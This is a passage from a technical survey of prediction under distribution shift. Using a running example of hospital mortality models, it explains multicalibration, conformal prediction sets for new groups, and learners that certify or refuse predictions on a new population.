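Universal adaptability guarantees that the average prediction in the new group will be close to the rate of the outcome there, but it does not guarantee how often the model will be right about individual patients. Suppose the developers correct the two-feature model so that it predicts 4%, 6%, 6% and 22%. If doctors use a cut-off of 50% to turn these risks into yes-or-no predictions, the model predicts survival for everyone. Its error rate therefore equals the death rate, which is 8.4% in the source data, 11.2% at Hospital 1 and 17.0% at Hospital 2. The model's average prediction is exactly right at both new hospitals, but its error rate at Hospital 2 is about twice that in the source data.

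A model with a perfect blood test could have the same averages and no errors. At the other extreme, Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that predicting the population average for everyone is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives every patient the same risk. They add that multicalibration over a rich family leads to low loss, because the predictions have to reflect every difference in risk that the family can detect. But the loss is low only relative to other predictors built from that family, so the error can still be high if the inputs carry little information.

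The averages are also correct only for the new hospital as a whole. For them to be correct for each ward or age band too, the source family must contain the density ratio multiplied by each of those groups. Ye and Li prove that the guarantee then holds for these groups in the new hospital.

The average is enough for some purposes, such as a health ministry estimating death rates in many districts with one model, or a hospital planning staffing. A doctor deciding whether to send one patient home needs to know more than the average. Developers could predict the error rate itself by applying the same method to a second model that estimates the chance that the first one is wrong.

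### Concept shift and extensions

If the risk for given inputs differs at the new hospital, the bias has a second term:

E_new[y − f(x)] = E_source[w(x) (y − f(x))] + E_new[new risk at x − source risk at x]

Suppose Hospital 1 is short of intensive-care beds, and every kind of patient has a risk 5 percentage points higher than in the source data. The death rate is 16.2%, while the model still predicts 11.2%. A larger family C can't reduce this gap, because it only reweights source patients, whose outcomes follow the old relation between inputs and risk. Label shift causes a similar problem, because the weights that would turn the source data into the new group depend on the outcome, and functions of the inputs alone can't express them in general.

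Unrecorded inputs also limit the method. In Ye and Li's simulations, when neither the auditor nor the grouping of the data used the group variables, the corrections hardly reduced the groups' average bias, even with flexible trees.

Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, extend the method to treatment effects, or how much a treatment would change the outcome for a patient with given inputs. They still assume that this effect depends on the inputs in the same way in the new group. They also assume that every kind of patient had some chance of getting each treatment, and that among patients with the same inputs, the choice of treatment was unrelated to how the patients would have fared.

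Their second setting drops the assumption about treatment choice for a large set of ordinary records, so doctors may have chosen treatments for reasons the records omit. A model trained on those records learns a distorted relation, which they correct with a small randomised trial, where chance decided the treatment. This can work because the trial's outcomes follow the right relation. Correcting a model for concept shift at the 21st hospital would likewise require outcomes that follow that hospital's own relation.

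### Tests against propensity-score weighting

The standard way to estimate an average in a new group is propensity-score weighting. An analyst trains a classifier to tell source cases from new ones, converts its probabilities into density ratios, and averages the source outcomes using those ratios as weights. Each new group requires a new classifier and access to the source records. With a multiaccurate predictor, the analyst only has to average the predictions for the new group.

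Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on two American health surveys linked to death records. Of the 20,050 adults in the source survey, 27.7% died within 15 years, as did 17.6% of the 19,738 in the target survey. The source survey sampled some demographic groups more heavily. They trained a random forest on the source survey and then corrected it with a linear auditor. The table gives the absolute error in the estimated death rate, in percentage points.

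| Group in the target survey | Actual rate | Source average | Weighting, one classifier | Weighting, one classifier per group | Random forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | 10.1 | 2.4 | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Aged 65 to 69 | 45.5% | 3.1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Aged 75 or over | 86.3% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
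| Black | 18.9% | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | 8.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Average over 12 groups by sex, age and ethnicity | – | 6.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The corrected forest had the lowest average error without training on any data from the target survey, but it wasn't the best method for every group. For people aged 18 to 24, it predicted a death rate of about 4.0% when the actual rate was 2.2%. That error is only about 1.8 percentage points, but it is large relative to such a rare outcome. Both surveys also covered the same country at about the same time, which makes the covariate shift assumption more plausible than it would be between very different hospitals.

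Kim and colleagues' second experiment tested more extreme shifts, using 31,319 online interviews as the source data to estimate how many people had voted in the 2014 midterm elections. They built artificial target groups by exaggerating the difference between the online sample and a higher-quality one. Weighting was nearly unbiased even under extreme shifts, but its estimates varied widely from sample to sample. Capping the largest weights reduced that variation but increased the bias. The forest corrected with a linear auditor had low error overall and varied less. With a tree as the auditor, the error stayed low if a tree had also generated the shift, but was considerable if a logistic formula had.

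In Ye and Li's simulations, tree auditors did much better than linear ones on curved groups and shifts that nobody had specified in advance. The two results are compatible because each auditor works when its family can approximate the density ratio. But a hospital with no data from the new group can't check which family can approximate it.

### Measuring multicalibration, and whether it beats ordinary calibration

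A natural measure of multicalibration is the largest calibration error in any group, but small groups have large errors by chance. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, therefore divide each group's error by the standard deviation it would have if the predictions were perfectly calibrated. They take the maximum over the groups and rescale it so that the whole population's error keeps its usual units. They measure each error with the Kuiper statistic, which is the largest total gap between predictions and outcomes over any range of predicted values, so they don't have to sort predictions into arbitrary bins.

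The adjustment can reverse a conclusion. Guy and colleagues predicted which of 134,094 Californian households owned a tablet computer, then recalibrated the model by isotonic regression, a standard method that fits a rising curve from predicted to observed rates and ignores groups. Their measure fell from 0.057 to 0.017. The unadjusted maximum, which mostly reflected noise in tiny groups, some with as few as ten households, rose from 0.41 to 0.53 and would have suggested that recalibration made the model worse.

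Isotonic regression was often the best or nearly the best method on the Californian data, even compared with methods designed for multicalibration. On a second dataset, of charity donors, a method that repeatedly refits the model with its earlier predictions as extra inputs was often better, though isotonic regression was still competitive. Ordinary calibration doesn't remove every group's bias. Among 10,680 households in one county, the worst group's error fell from 7.2 to 4.5 standard deviations. Some of the remaining error may be due to chance, since the measure is the largest error among up to 1,000 groups.

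*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) is more favourable to special methods. Correcting a model after training generally lowered its multicalibration error further, but on one dataset the error was already low and correction could add little. Good overall accuracy doesn't show whether correction will help much. In Ye and Li's simulations, random forests often had a lower squared error than linear models but could be more biased in particular groups.

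Correction can also reduce accuracy slightly. With unlimited data, each correction lowers the squared error, but on a finite sample later corrections increasingly fit noise. Ye and Li found that the corrected models had lower squared error than the originals but slightly higher error than ordinary boosting, which minimizes only overall error. Using more groups and finer ranges of predicted risk improved calibration but could slightly raise the squared error. Choosing the stopping point by cross-validation worked well across their settings. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) study a version already used at web scale. They also found on real data that developers need to stop early, using held-out cases to decide when.

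For the 21st hospital, the developers could reasonably compare the original model, the same model after isotonic regression, and a multicalibrated version. They can leave out each source hospital in turn and compare its death rate with the average risk that each version predicts. If isotonic regression does as well as the multicalibrated version at the held-out hospitals, there is little reason to use the more complicated method.

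## Prediction sets that cover cases from a new group

A model whose predictions are right on average at a new hospital may still be far off for one patient. A prediction set can express this uncertainty as a range or list of possible outcomes with a stated coverage, the probability that the set contains the true outcome. Conformal prediction methods can build such sets around any model, whatever the distribution of the data. However, they need an assumption about which cases are comparable, and the usual assumption fails at the 21st hospital.

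### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a model f predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Split conformal prediction, the simplest method, turns the predictions into intervals:

1. Train the model on some of the source patients and set the rest aside for calibration.
2. Give each calibration patient a score, here the model's error in days, |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort the n scores and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable chance of a miss. This score is the threshold T.
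4. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score would be at most T. Here that is the interval from f(x) − T to f(x) + T.

With 99 calibration patients and α = 10%, T is the 90th smallest error. If T is four days, a patient with a predicted stay of six days gets an interval of two to ten days.

If the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, the new patient's error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true however bad the model is, though a bad model will give wide intervals. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the score for each possible result can be one minus its predicted probability. A set that contains both death and survival means the model can't rule out either.

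A patient at the 21st hospital is not exchangeable with patients from the other 20. If errors follow a normal curve and are 1.5 times as large at the new hospital, intervals built for 90% coverage cover only 73% of its patients. If they are twice as large, coverage falls to 59%.

### No guarantee for every individual or every small group

Coverage can also be uneven among the source hospitals' own patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose intervals are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Each patient would prefer an interval that has a 95% chance of being right given their own age, history and symptoms.

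Earlier work had shown that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution. When inputs are continuous, no two patients match exactly, so no amount of data can rule out an abrupt change in outcomes at a particular patient's inputs. A method that covers every individual under every distribution must therefore produce sets of infinite average length. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that similar limits apply to intervals for the average or median outcome at given inputs.

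Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to get it is to use sets that miss only 0.5% of all patients. These can miss at most 0.5%/10% = 5% of any such group, by the same division that limits the error in a hidden group. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better, so the sets have to be as long as 99.5% sets. With normal errors, that makes them 43% longer than 95% sets, and the difference can be much greater when extreme errors are more common.

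The requirement makes the prediction sets so large because "every group" includes groups that nobody would define, such as an arbitrary collection of dissimilar patients. The sets can be smaller when the family of groups is limited. In one method from the same paper, each sufficiently large group in the family gets its own threshold, and each patient gets the highest threshold of any group they belong to. The resulting sets are close to the smallest of this form if the family's VC dimension is well below δn/log²n, where δ is the smallest share of patients that counts as a group and n is the number of calibration cases. If each group consists of all patients within some distance of a point in a space of 30 inputs, the VC dimension is 31. With δ = 10%, δn/log²n is about 12 for 10,000 calibration patients and 524 for a million, so 10,000 patients are probably too few, though the theorem doesn't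 specify the constant.

### Coverage for listed groups and chosen shifts

If the groups on a list don't overlap, developers can calibrate each one separately, but overlapping groups need a different method. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) replaces the single threshold with one that varies with the inputs, for example the sum of one adjustment for each group the patient belongs to. The method fits these adjustments by quantile regression, which aims to leave a share α of the scores above the threshold. The fit includes the new patient with a guessed outcome, and the prediction set contains every guess whose score is at or below the resulting threshold.

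At the best fit, no change to a group's adjustment would improve it, which means that about a share α of that group's scores are above the threshold. Coverage in each listed group is therefore at least 1 − α, and if the scores have a continuous distribution it is at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share)

With 10,000 calibration patients and a group that makes up 5% of them, the last term is 4 points for a list of 20 groups and 86 points for the 431 groups defined earlier. The lower limit still holds for the longer list, but the formula no longer rules out sets that are far too wide. A version that randomises the set gives coverage of exactly 1 − α. In simulations, ordinary quantile regression that left the new patient out of the fit had noticeably low coverage when the number of adjustments was 5% to 10% of the number of calibration cases.

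The same method covers new groups under covariate shift if their density ratio belongs to the chosen family. Universal adaptability requires the same condition, but it limits biased predictions rather than missed outcomes. A family with age bands, for instance, maintains coverage at a hospital that differs from the source data only in its mix of ages. Gibbs and colleagues can also use a family rich enough to approximate any covariate shift, but then they estimate the coverage under each shift instead of guaranteeing 90%.

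None of this helps if patients with the same inputs stay longer at the new hospital because it has nowhere to discharge them to. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that users rarely know the right family of shifts in advance and that the sets can be too large to be useful. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to overlapping groups defined partly by the outcome, such as patients over 80 who die.

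### New mixtures of known groups

Sometimes the new hospital's patients all come from known groups but in different proportions. Suppose an interval of plus or minus four days covers 95% of patients from home and 60% of those from nursing homes. It then covers 91.5% of all patients at a hospital where a tenth come from nursing homes, and 77.5% where half do. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that weighting the groups gives finite-sample coverage under such changes, provided no group is extremely rare in the calibration data.

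Often nobody knows the new proportions. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, estimate them with a second model, a classifier that predicts from a case's inputs which group it came from. If the classifier gives group k a probability λ_k, the threshold is the smallest q for which

Σ λ_k × (number of group k's calibration scores at or below q) / (n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α

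where n_k is the number of calibration cases from group k. One version of the method uses the probabilities for each case separately, and the other averages them over all the new cases and uses a single threshold.

The guarantee depends on the classifier. If it mistakes nursing-home patients for patients from home, the threshold will be too low and the intervals too short. Wang and colleagues prove coverage for the case-by-case version when the classifier is the best possible or is multicalibrated over every possible mixture, while the averaging version needs only multiaccuracy. They argue that well-trained models are often close to multicalibrated without special correction, but a hospital with no group labels for its own patients can't check this.

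The proof for the case-by-case version also seems to have a gap. It treats a patient whose inputs could belong to two groups as a typical member of each, but such patients may be easier or harder to predict than the rest. Suppose half the patients come from hospital A, where 90% have large errors and 10% medium ones, and half from hospital B, where 80% have small errors and 20% medium ones. If only the patients with medium errors look alike at both hospitals, then even with a perfect classifier, a coverage target of 50% results in 45% coverage. The averaging version avoids this problem because it uses only the overall proportions.

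Wang and colleagues tested both versions on photographs from 26 groups. They used 100 random mixtures of the groups, most of them dominated by a few groups, and aimed for 95% coverage. Ordinary split conformal prediction fell below the target on some mixtures, while both new versions stayed close to it on all of them. Using the most difficult group's threshold everywhere kept coverage above 95% but made the sets much larger than necessary. This option needs no classifier, so a hospital that doubts its classifier could use it instead. A third method weights calibration images by their similarity to the new image and needs no group labels. It reached the target on most mixtures, but its coverage is not guaranteed.

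### Hierarchical conformal prediction

For a hospital that isn't a mixture of the others, the unit of calibration has to be the hospital. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, assume that the source groups and the new one are exchangeable, including in their sizes, and that the cases within each group are exchangeable too. Random draws of hospitals, and of patients within them, satisfy this assumption. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), works as follows:

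1. Divide the source hospitals into training hospitals and K calibration hospitals.
2. Train a model on the training hospitals.
3. Calculate a score for every patient at the calibration hospitals.
4. Give each calibration hospital a total weight of 1/(K + 1), and divide it equally among that hospital's patients.
5. Place the remaining weight of 1/(K + 1) on a score of infinity, to stand for the new hospital's unknown scores.
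6. Find the smallest threshold T for which the scores at or below T have a total weight of at least 1 − α.
7. For a patient at the new hospital, include every outcome whose score would be at most T.

Coverage is then at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1). The lower bound would hold if the new hospital's scores were known and replaced the infinite one. The threshold would then cover at least 1 − α of patients on average across the K + 1 hospitals, weighted equally. Any of these hospitals could equally well have been the new one, so a patient from the new hospital would be covered with probability at least 1 − α. Using infinity in place of the unknown scores can only raise the threshold, so the bound still holds.

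The weight on infinity determines how many hospitals the method needs. If 1/(K + 1) is greater than α, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible outcome. A finite threshold therefore requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration hospitals, which is 9 for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%, however many patients each hospital has. The threshold is still extreme just above the minimum. With ten calibration hospitals, the finite scores have a total weight of 10/11, so a 90% set uses the 99% quantile of those scores.

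| Calibration hospitals | Quantile used for 90% coverage | Quantile used for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% (the highest score) | No finite set |
| 10 | 99% | No finite set |
| 19 | 94.7% | 100% (the highest score) |
| 20 | 94.5% | 99.75% |
| 50 | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 96.0% |

If a consortium of 20 hospitals trains on ten and calibrates on ten, it can't produce 95% prediction sets. Calibrating on 19 would allow them but leave only one hospital for training. Lee and colleagues avoid this tradeoff with a version of the jackknife+. It trains 20 models, each without one hospital, and scores each hospital's patients with the model trained without that hospital. The guaranteed coverage is 1 − 2α instead of 1 − α. With 20 hospitals and α = 5%, the intervals are finite and have guaranteed coverage of 90%, although they again depend on nearly the most extreme errors.

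Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) had already proposed several methods for the same problem in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*. One pools the groups with equal weight but puts no weight on infinity. It gives a finite set for any number of groups, but with ten calibration groups and a 90% target, its guaranteed coverage is 81.8%. Another picks one random case from each group and applies ordinary conformal prediction to those cases. This is valid but discards most of the data, so the interval can vary considerably with which cases are picked. Lee and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with a target of 80%, using half the groups for calibration.

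| Method | Coverage, 20 groups of 2 | Interval length | Coverage, 100 groups of 5 | Interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5% | 5.4 | 81.3% | 3.8 |
| Pooling with no weight on infinity | 76.6% | 4.4 | 79.5% | 3.7 |
| One random case per group | 81.8% | 4.8 | 80.5% | 3.9 |

The choice between HCP and a pooling method hardly matters with 100 groups. With 20, HCP gives longer intervals, but the pooling method can miss its coverage target.

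### Coverage is an average over new hospitals

The forecast intervals described earlier are for a model's average error at a new hospital, whereas HCP's sets are for one patient's outcome there. HCP's 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all the new hospitals that could have been drawn and over the possible draws of source hospitals. If coverage is 95% at nine out of ten new hospitals and 45% at the tenth, the average is 90% and the guarantee holds. The method does not identify in advance which hospital will have the low coverage.

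A limit on the average miss rate still limits how often coverage can be very low. If the average miss rate is at most α, the chance of a miss rate above c × α is at most 1/c. For α = 10%, the chance that coverage at the new hospital is below 50% is therefore at most 20%.

Lee and colleagues call their stronger guarantee second-moment coverage. It requires the average of the squared miss rate to be at most α², which gives very high miss rates much more weight. The chance of a miss rate above c × α is then at most 1/c², which lowers the 20% in the example to 4%.

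Their method for this, HCP², requires at least two outcomes for the same inputs, such as two blood-pressure readings after the same treatment of the same patient. If a set misses each outcome independently with probability p, it misses both with probability p². HCP² therefore takes the lower score of each pair and calibrates on these lower scores at level 1 − α². The weight on infinity must be at most α², so the minimum number of calibration groups rises to 99 for 90% coverage and 399 for 95%.

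The theorem covers only repeated measurements of the same inputs, but a hospital's patients all have different inputs. The argument about pairs appears to need only two independent cases from each group, so a similar limit on a hospital's overall miss rate may be possible, but the paper doesn't give one.

Lee and colleagues tested both methods on a simplified simulation of the weather, with 800 calibration starting points and 50 slightly different runs from each. The target was 80%. For short-range forecasts, HCP² lengthened the intervals by only 6%. For longer-range forecasts, HCP's misses were concentrated on particular starting points, and HCP² had to more than double the average length, from 10.4 to 22.0. In other simulations, the stronger guarantee barely lengthened the intervals when the score divided each error by a good estimate of how variable the outcome was at those inputs. Such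 a score tends to make coverage more even, so developers could also use it with plain HCP.

### Using a few outcomes from the new group

HCP is designed for the first patient from a new hospital. If the hospital already has outcomes for 20 patients, the method doesn't use them. Simply adding those 20 patients to the calibration data would break the guarantee, because their number doesn't arise in the same way as the sizes of the other groups.

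Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, solve this by borrowing a size from another group. When o outcomes from the new group are known, their method (GHCP) has these steps:

1. From the source groups with more than o cases, choose a pool, such as those with sizes closest to o. Train a general model on the remaining groups.
2. Pick one group from the pool at random, treat the new group as if it had that group's size, and discard that group's data.
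3. In every group still in the pool, and in the new group, use the first o/2 outcomes (rounded down) to calculate a local average. Blend it with the general model's predictions.
4. Score the other cases, and give every group the same total weight, as in HCP.
5. Within the new group, put weight on infinity only for the cases whose outcomes are still unknown.

With a pool of ten groups of 21 cases each and 20 known outcomes, the weight on infinity is 0.9%, compared with 9.1% for HCP with ten calibration groups. In the same setting, 14 known outcomes are enough for a finite 95% set, which HCP can't produce.

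The guarantee is again coverage of at least 1 − α on average over new groups. It requires exchangeable groups, independent draws within each group, and group sizes that are independent of the groups' distributions. The last condition is doubtful for hospitals, since large referral centres tend to have sicker patients. Mallick and colleagues simulated violations of this condition. When the correlation between a group's size and its average outcome was 0.75 and 20 outcomes were known, coverage was 89.1%, within sampling error of the 90% target.

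They also compared GHCP with HCP on simulated data and on incomes from the 2018 American Community Survey. In the survey data, the groups were 212 areas of California, and the people were full-time workers aged 25 to 54 who had immigrated since 2000. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 20 source areas and one new area, and predicted one person's annual income. The target coverage was 90% throughout.

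| Method and known outcomes | Simulated coverage | Simulated length | Income coverage | Income interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | 92.6% | 33.5 | 98.3% | $531,277 |
| GHCP, 0 | 92.4% | 34.2 | 98.3% | $523,195 |
| GHCP, 5 | 92.5% | 27.5 | 97.0% | $315,773 |
| GHCP, 10 | 91.8% | 21.2 | 96.3% | $247,714 |
| GHCP, 15 | 91.0% | 17.5 | 95.0% | $200,557 |
| GHCP, 20 | 89.3% | 13.6 | 93.8% | $174,906 |

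Most of the gain in the simulation came from learning the new group's average. Without that step, 20 known outcomes shortened the intervals only to 26.7. The simulation favoured the method because each group had its own large shift in outcomes, which the inputs couldn't predict.

For incomes, much of the improvement comes from avoiding HCP's 99% quantile, which a few very high earners can make very large. When Mallick and colleagues lowered the target from 90% to 80%, where HCP uses a less extreme quantile, using 20 known outcomes shortened the intervals by 26%, compared with 67% at the 90% target. At the 90% target, the pooling method of Dunn and colleagues, which uses no data from the new area, produced even shorter intervals ($152,895) but covered 88.2%. An interval $175,000 long gives little information about one person's income, however reliable it is.

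Mallick and colleagues tested ordinary conformal prediction within the new area by training a model on half of the area's few outcomes and calibrating it on the other half. They left out the obvious alternative of keeping the model from the source hospitals and using all of the new hospital's outcomes for calibration. With 20 outcomes, the threshold for 90% coverage would be the 19th smallest error. If the hospital's future patients are exchangeable with those 20, the coverage guarantee applies to that hospital, with no assumption about how it resembles the others. With fewer than nine outcomes, however, the hospital can't get a finite 90% set on its own and would have to use data from other hospitals.

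## Using data from the new group before and after deployment

The 21st hospital can usually supply some records of its own before it starts using a model. Records without outcomes are often available first, because outcomes such as recovery take time to observe. Ben-David and colleagues proved that such records are not enough to guarantee a low error when the learner must always return a predictor. Stronger guarantees are possible if the learner is allowed not to return one.

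### Certifying a predictor or rejecting the new group

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, call their version TDS learning. The learner receives source cases with outcomes and new cases without them. It either accepts the new group and returns a predictor, or rejects the group. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

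- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its predictor has an error of at most ε in the new group.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could be sound by rejecting every hospital. Soundness holds however the new group's inputs differ, but the basic version assumes that one rule in the hypothesis class is right about every case in both groups, so λ, the lowest combined error of any single predictor, is zero. If λ is higher, no learner of this kind can avoid an error that grows in proportion to it.

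One of their algorithms looks for cases on which the source data leave room for doubt:

1. Train a predictor on the source cases by ERM, to an error far below ε.
2. Consider every predictor in the class that is nearly identical to it on the source distribution. With high probability, the shared rule is among them.
3. For each new case, check whether any two of these predictors disagree.
4. Reject the new group if they disagree on too many of its cases. (For weighted sums of inputs, the limit is three quarters of ε.)
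5. Otherwise accept, and return the trained predictor.

Suppose the only input is a blood value between 0 and 1, and each predictor in the class predicts death below some cut-off. The highest value among source patients who died is 0.40, and the lowest among survivors is 0.42. All the cut-offs that fit these data lie between the two values, so they can disagree only about patients in that range. If 1% of the new patients are in the range, the trained cut-off is wrong about at most 1% of the new patients, and the learner accepts. If 30% are in the range, it rejects. The result is not affected if the new hospital has far more patients near 0.9 than the source hospitals did.

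For weighted sums of 30 inputs with the cut-off fixed at zero and ε = 5%, the algorithm needs about 14,700 source cases with outcomes and 1,000 new cases without them, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This assumes the source inputs are independent and normally distributed. If the cut-off can move, the number of source cases needed may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For instance, when nearly every source patient survives, it is hard to tell from the data in which direction risk increases. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan handle such cases by also comparing averages of products of the inputs between the two groups. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends TDS learning to neural networks and numerical outcomes.

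No check on unlabelled records can confirm that one rule fits both groups. In the earlier example of odd and even blood values, all the source patients survived, so every cut-off that fits them predicts survival for nearly all the new patients. The learner would accept the new hospital even if all the new patients had died, in which case its predictor would be wrong about nearly every one.

### Refusing individual patients

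Rejecting a whole hospital is wasteful if the model is unreliable only for its transferred patients. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues had already proposed PQ learning in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), naming it after the source distribution P and the new distribution Q. The learner returns a predictor and a rule for refusing individual cases. The share of source patients refused plus the share of new patients given a wrong prediction must be at most ε.

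Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a predictor h on the source cases.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with h on the source cases but disagrees with it on many of the new cases not yet refused.
3. Refuse every case on which h and the rival disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Stop when there is no such rival.

If h were still wrong on many of the remaining new cases, the true rule would be a rival, so the search would have continued. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains that each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the new cases, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) bases a statistical test on Rejectron.

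The guarantee needs about d/ε² source cases and as many unlabelled new ones, where d is the VC dimension. With d = 50 and ε = 5%, that is 20,000 of each, ignoring constants and logarithms. A small rural hospital might need decades to admit that many patients. Without a shift, 1,000 source cases would be enough, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the extra cases are unavoidable in the worst case.

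The share of new patients the learner refuses is at most the share of source patients it refuses plus the total variation distance between the two groups. This distance is the largest difference between the groups in the share of patients whose inputs fall in any one set. If 30% of the new patients are transfers and the source hospitals had none, the distance is at least 30%, and the learner may have to refuse all the transfers.

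The guaranteed error rate is also measured over all new patients, including those for whom the learner refuses to make a prediction. Suppose ε is 5% and the learner refuses 900 of 1,000 new patients. It could be wrong about 50 of the remaining 100 and still meet the guarantee. A hospital should therefore divide ε by the share of patients who receive a prediction to bound the error rate among those patients.

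Noise makes the guarantee much weaker. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best shared predictor has an error of η in both groups, errors and refusals can't in general be reduced below the order of √η. If η is 1%, for example, errors or refusals are on the order of 10%.

In a small experiment, they trained a model on lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. A version of the method that doesn't use the training labels achieved high accuracy, and the letters it declined to classify were mostly capitals. But they advise against PQ learning when the refusals would fall mainly on people missing from the training data. For a face classifier trained on light-skinned people, they recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning.

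### Small differences, and the equivalence of the two models

The original TDS algorithms could reject a hospital whose inputs differed only slightly from the training inputs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) requires the learner to accept whenever the total variation distance between the two input distributions is at most a chosen tolerance θ. When the learner accepts, its error is guaranteed to be at most a constant times λ, plus 2θ + ε.

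One can also build a tolerant learner from a PQ learner. Suppose the PQ learner refuses at most 2% of source patients and makes wrong predictions for at most 2% of new ones. If the distance between the two groups is at most 5%, it refuses at most 7% of new patients. The tolerant learner accepts if the measured share of refusals is at most 8%, which allows one percentage point for sampling error, and then uses the predictor for everyone. Even if every prediction for the patients the PQ learner refused is wrong, the error is at most 8% + 2% = 10%.

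Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, made PQ learning much faster for several classes of rules. Their method compares source patients with new patients, separately for those predicted to die and those predicted to survive, and refuses cases in regions where new patients are far more common than source patients. Noise still weakens the guarantee. If the best shared rule is wrong about 1% of patients in each group, no rule does better on the source data, and the learner may refuse 10% of source patients, the method guarantees only that the error is at most 1% + (1% + 1%)/10% = 21%, plus ε.

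These fast algorithms assume that the source inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as the normal. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved in May that without any such assumption, TDS learning and PQ learning are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor in computing time. It was already clear that a PQ learner can serve as a TDS learner. To go the other way, they use the TDS learner's rejections. A learner that rejects a sample of m new cases must be able to tell them from source cases, and this yields a test that does slightly better than chance on a single case, by an amount on the order of 1/m. Their algorithm combines many such tests to divide the cases into three kinds of region:

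- where the TDS learner accepts, it uses that learner's predictor
- where nearly all the cases come from the new group, it refuses to predict
- where nearly all the cases come from the source group, it makes an arbitrary prediction, which affects few new patients.

The equivalence implies that TDS learning is probably intractable even for weighted sums of inputs with a cut-off, when the source distribution is unrestricted. An efficient algorithm would also solve the harder problem of learning rules that require many such sums to pass their cut-offs at once. Whether this can be done in polynomial time even for two sums is a long-standing open question. The evidence of hardness rests on open problems and cryptographic assumptions, and it concerns the worst case. Hospital records mix yes-or-no facts, skewed measurements and missing values, so the assumptions behind the fast algorithms are also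 doubtful for them.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for learners that, before receiving data from the new group, can obtain the outcome for any input they choose. This might suit a laboratory that can run new experiments, but a hospital cannot observe outcomes for hypothetical patients.

### Shift multiaccuracy

The standard guarantees also count some of the noise twice. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed judging a predictor h by its shift multiaccuracy error:

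SMAE(h) = max over f in H of (Pr_new[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − Pr_source[f(x) ≠ y])

Suppose a candidate f is wrong about 5% of source patients and disagrees with h about 12% of new ones. The difference is 7 points, and the SMAE is the largest such difference over all candidates in the class H. It can be estimated without any outcomes from the new group, and it limits the error there:

err_new(h) ≤ SMAE(h) + λ

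The proof is similar to that of the earlier bound with λ. If f is the predictor that achieves λ, then h disagrees with f on at most a fraction err_source(f) + SMAE(h) of the new patients, and f is wrong about a fraction err_new(f) of them.

Training can bring the SMAE close to the discrepancy, which is the largest increase, from the source group to the new one, in disagreement between h and any candidate. Suppose the best predictor has an error of 5% in each group, so λ is 10%, and the discrepancy is 3%. The new approach adds λ and the discrepancy, which gives 13%. The older approach also adds the lowest source error, for a total of 18%.

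To achieve these gains, the predictor may have to make random choices, as in multi-distribution learning. Stavropoulos also proves that, for weighted sums with a cut-off and normally distributed source inputs, the computing time of a broad family of algorithms must grow at least as fast as the number of inputs raised to a power proportional to 1/ε. And λ still depends on outcomes that the hospital doesn't have.

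### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Practical methods estimate a model's accuracy on the new group but don't guarantee it. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence in its predictions. If a model gives a patient a 20% risk of death and predicts survival, its confidence is 80%. Average confidence equals accuracy when, at each level of predicted risk, the share of patients who die matches that risk.

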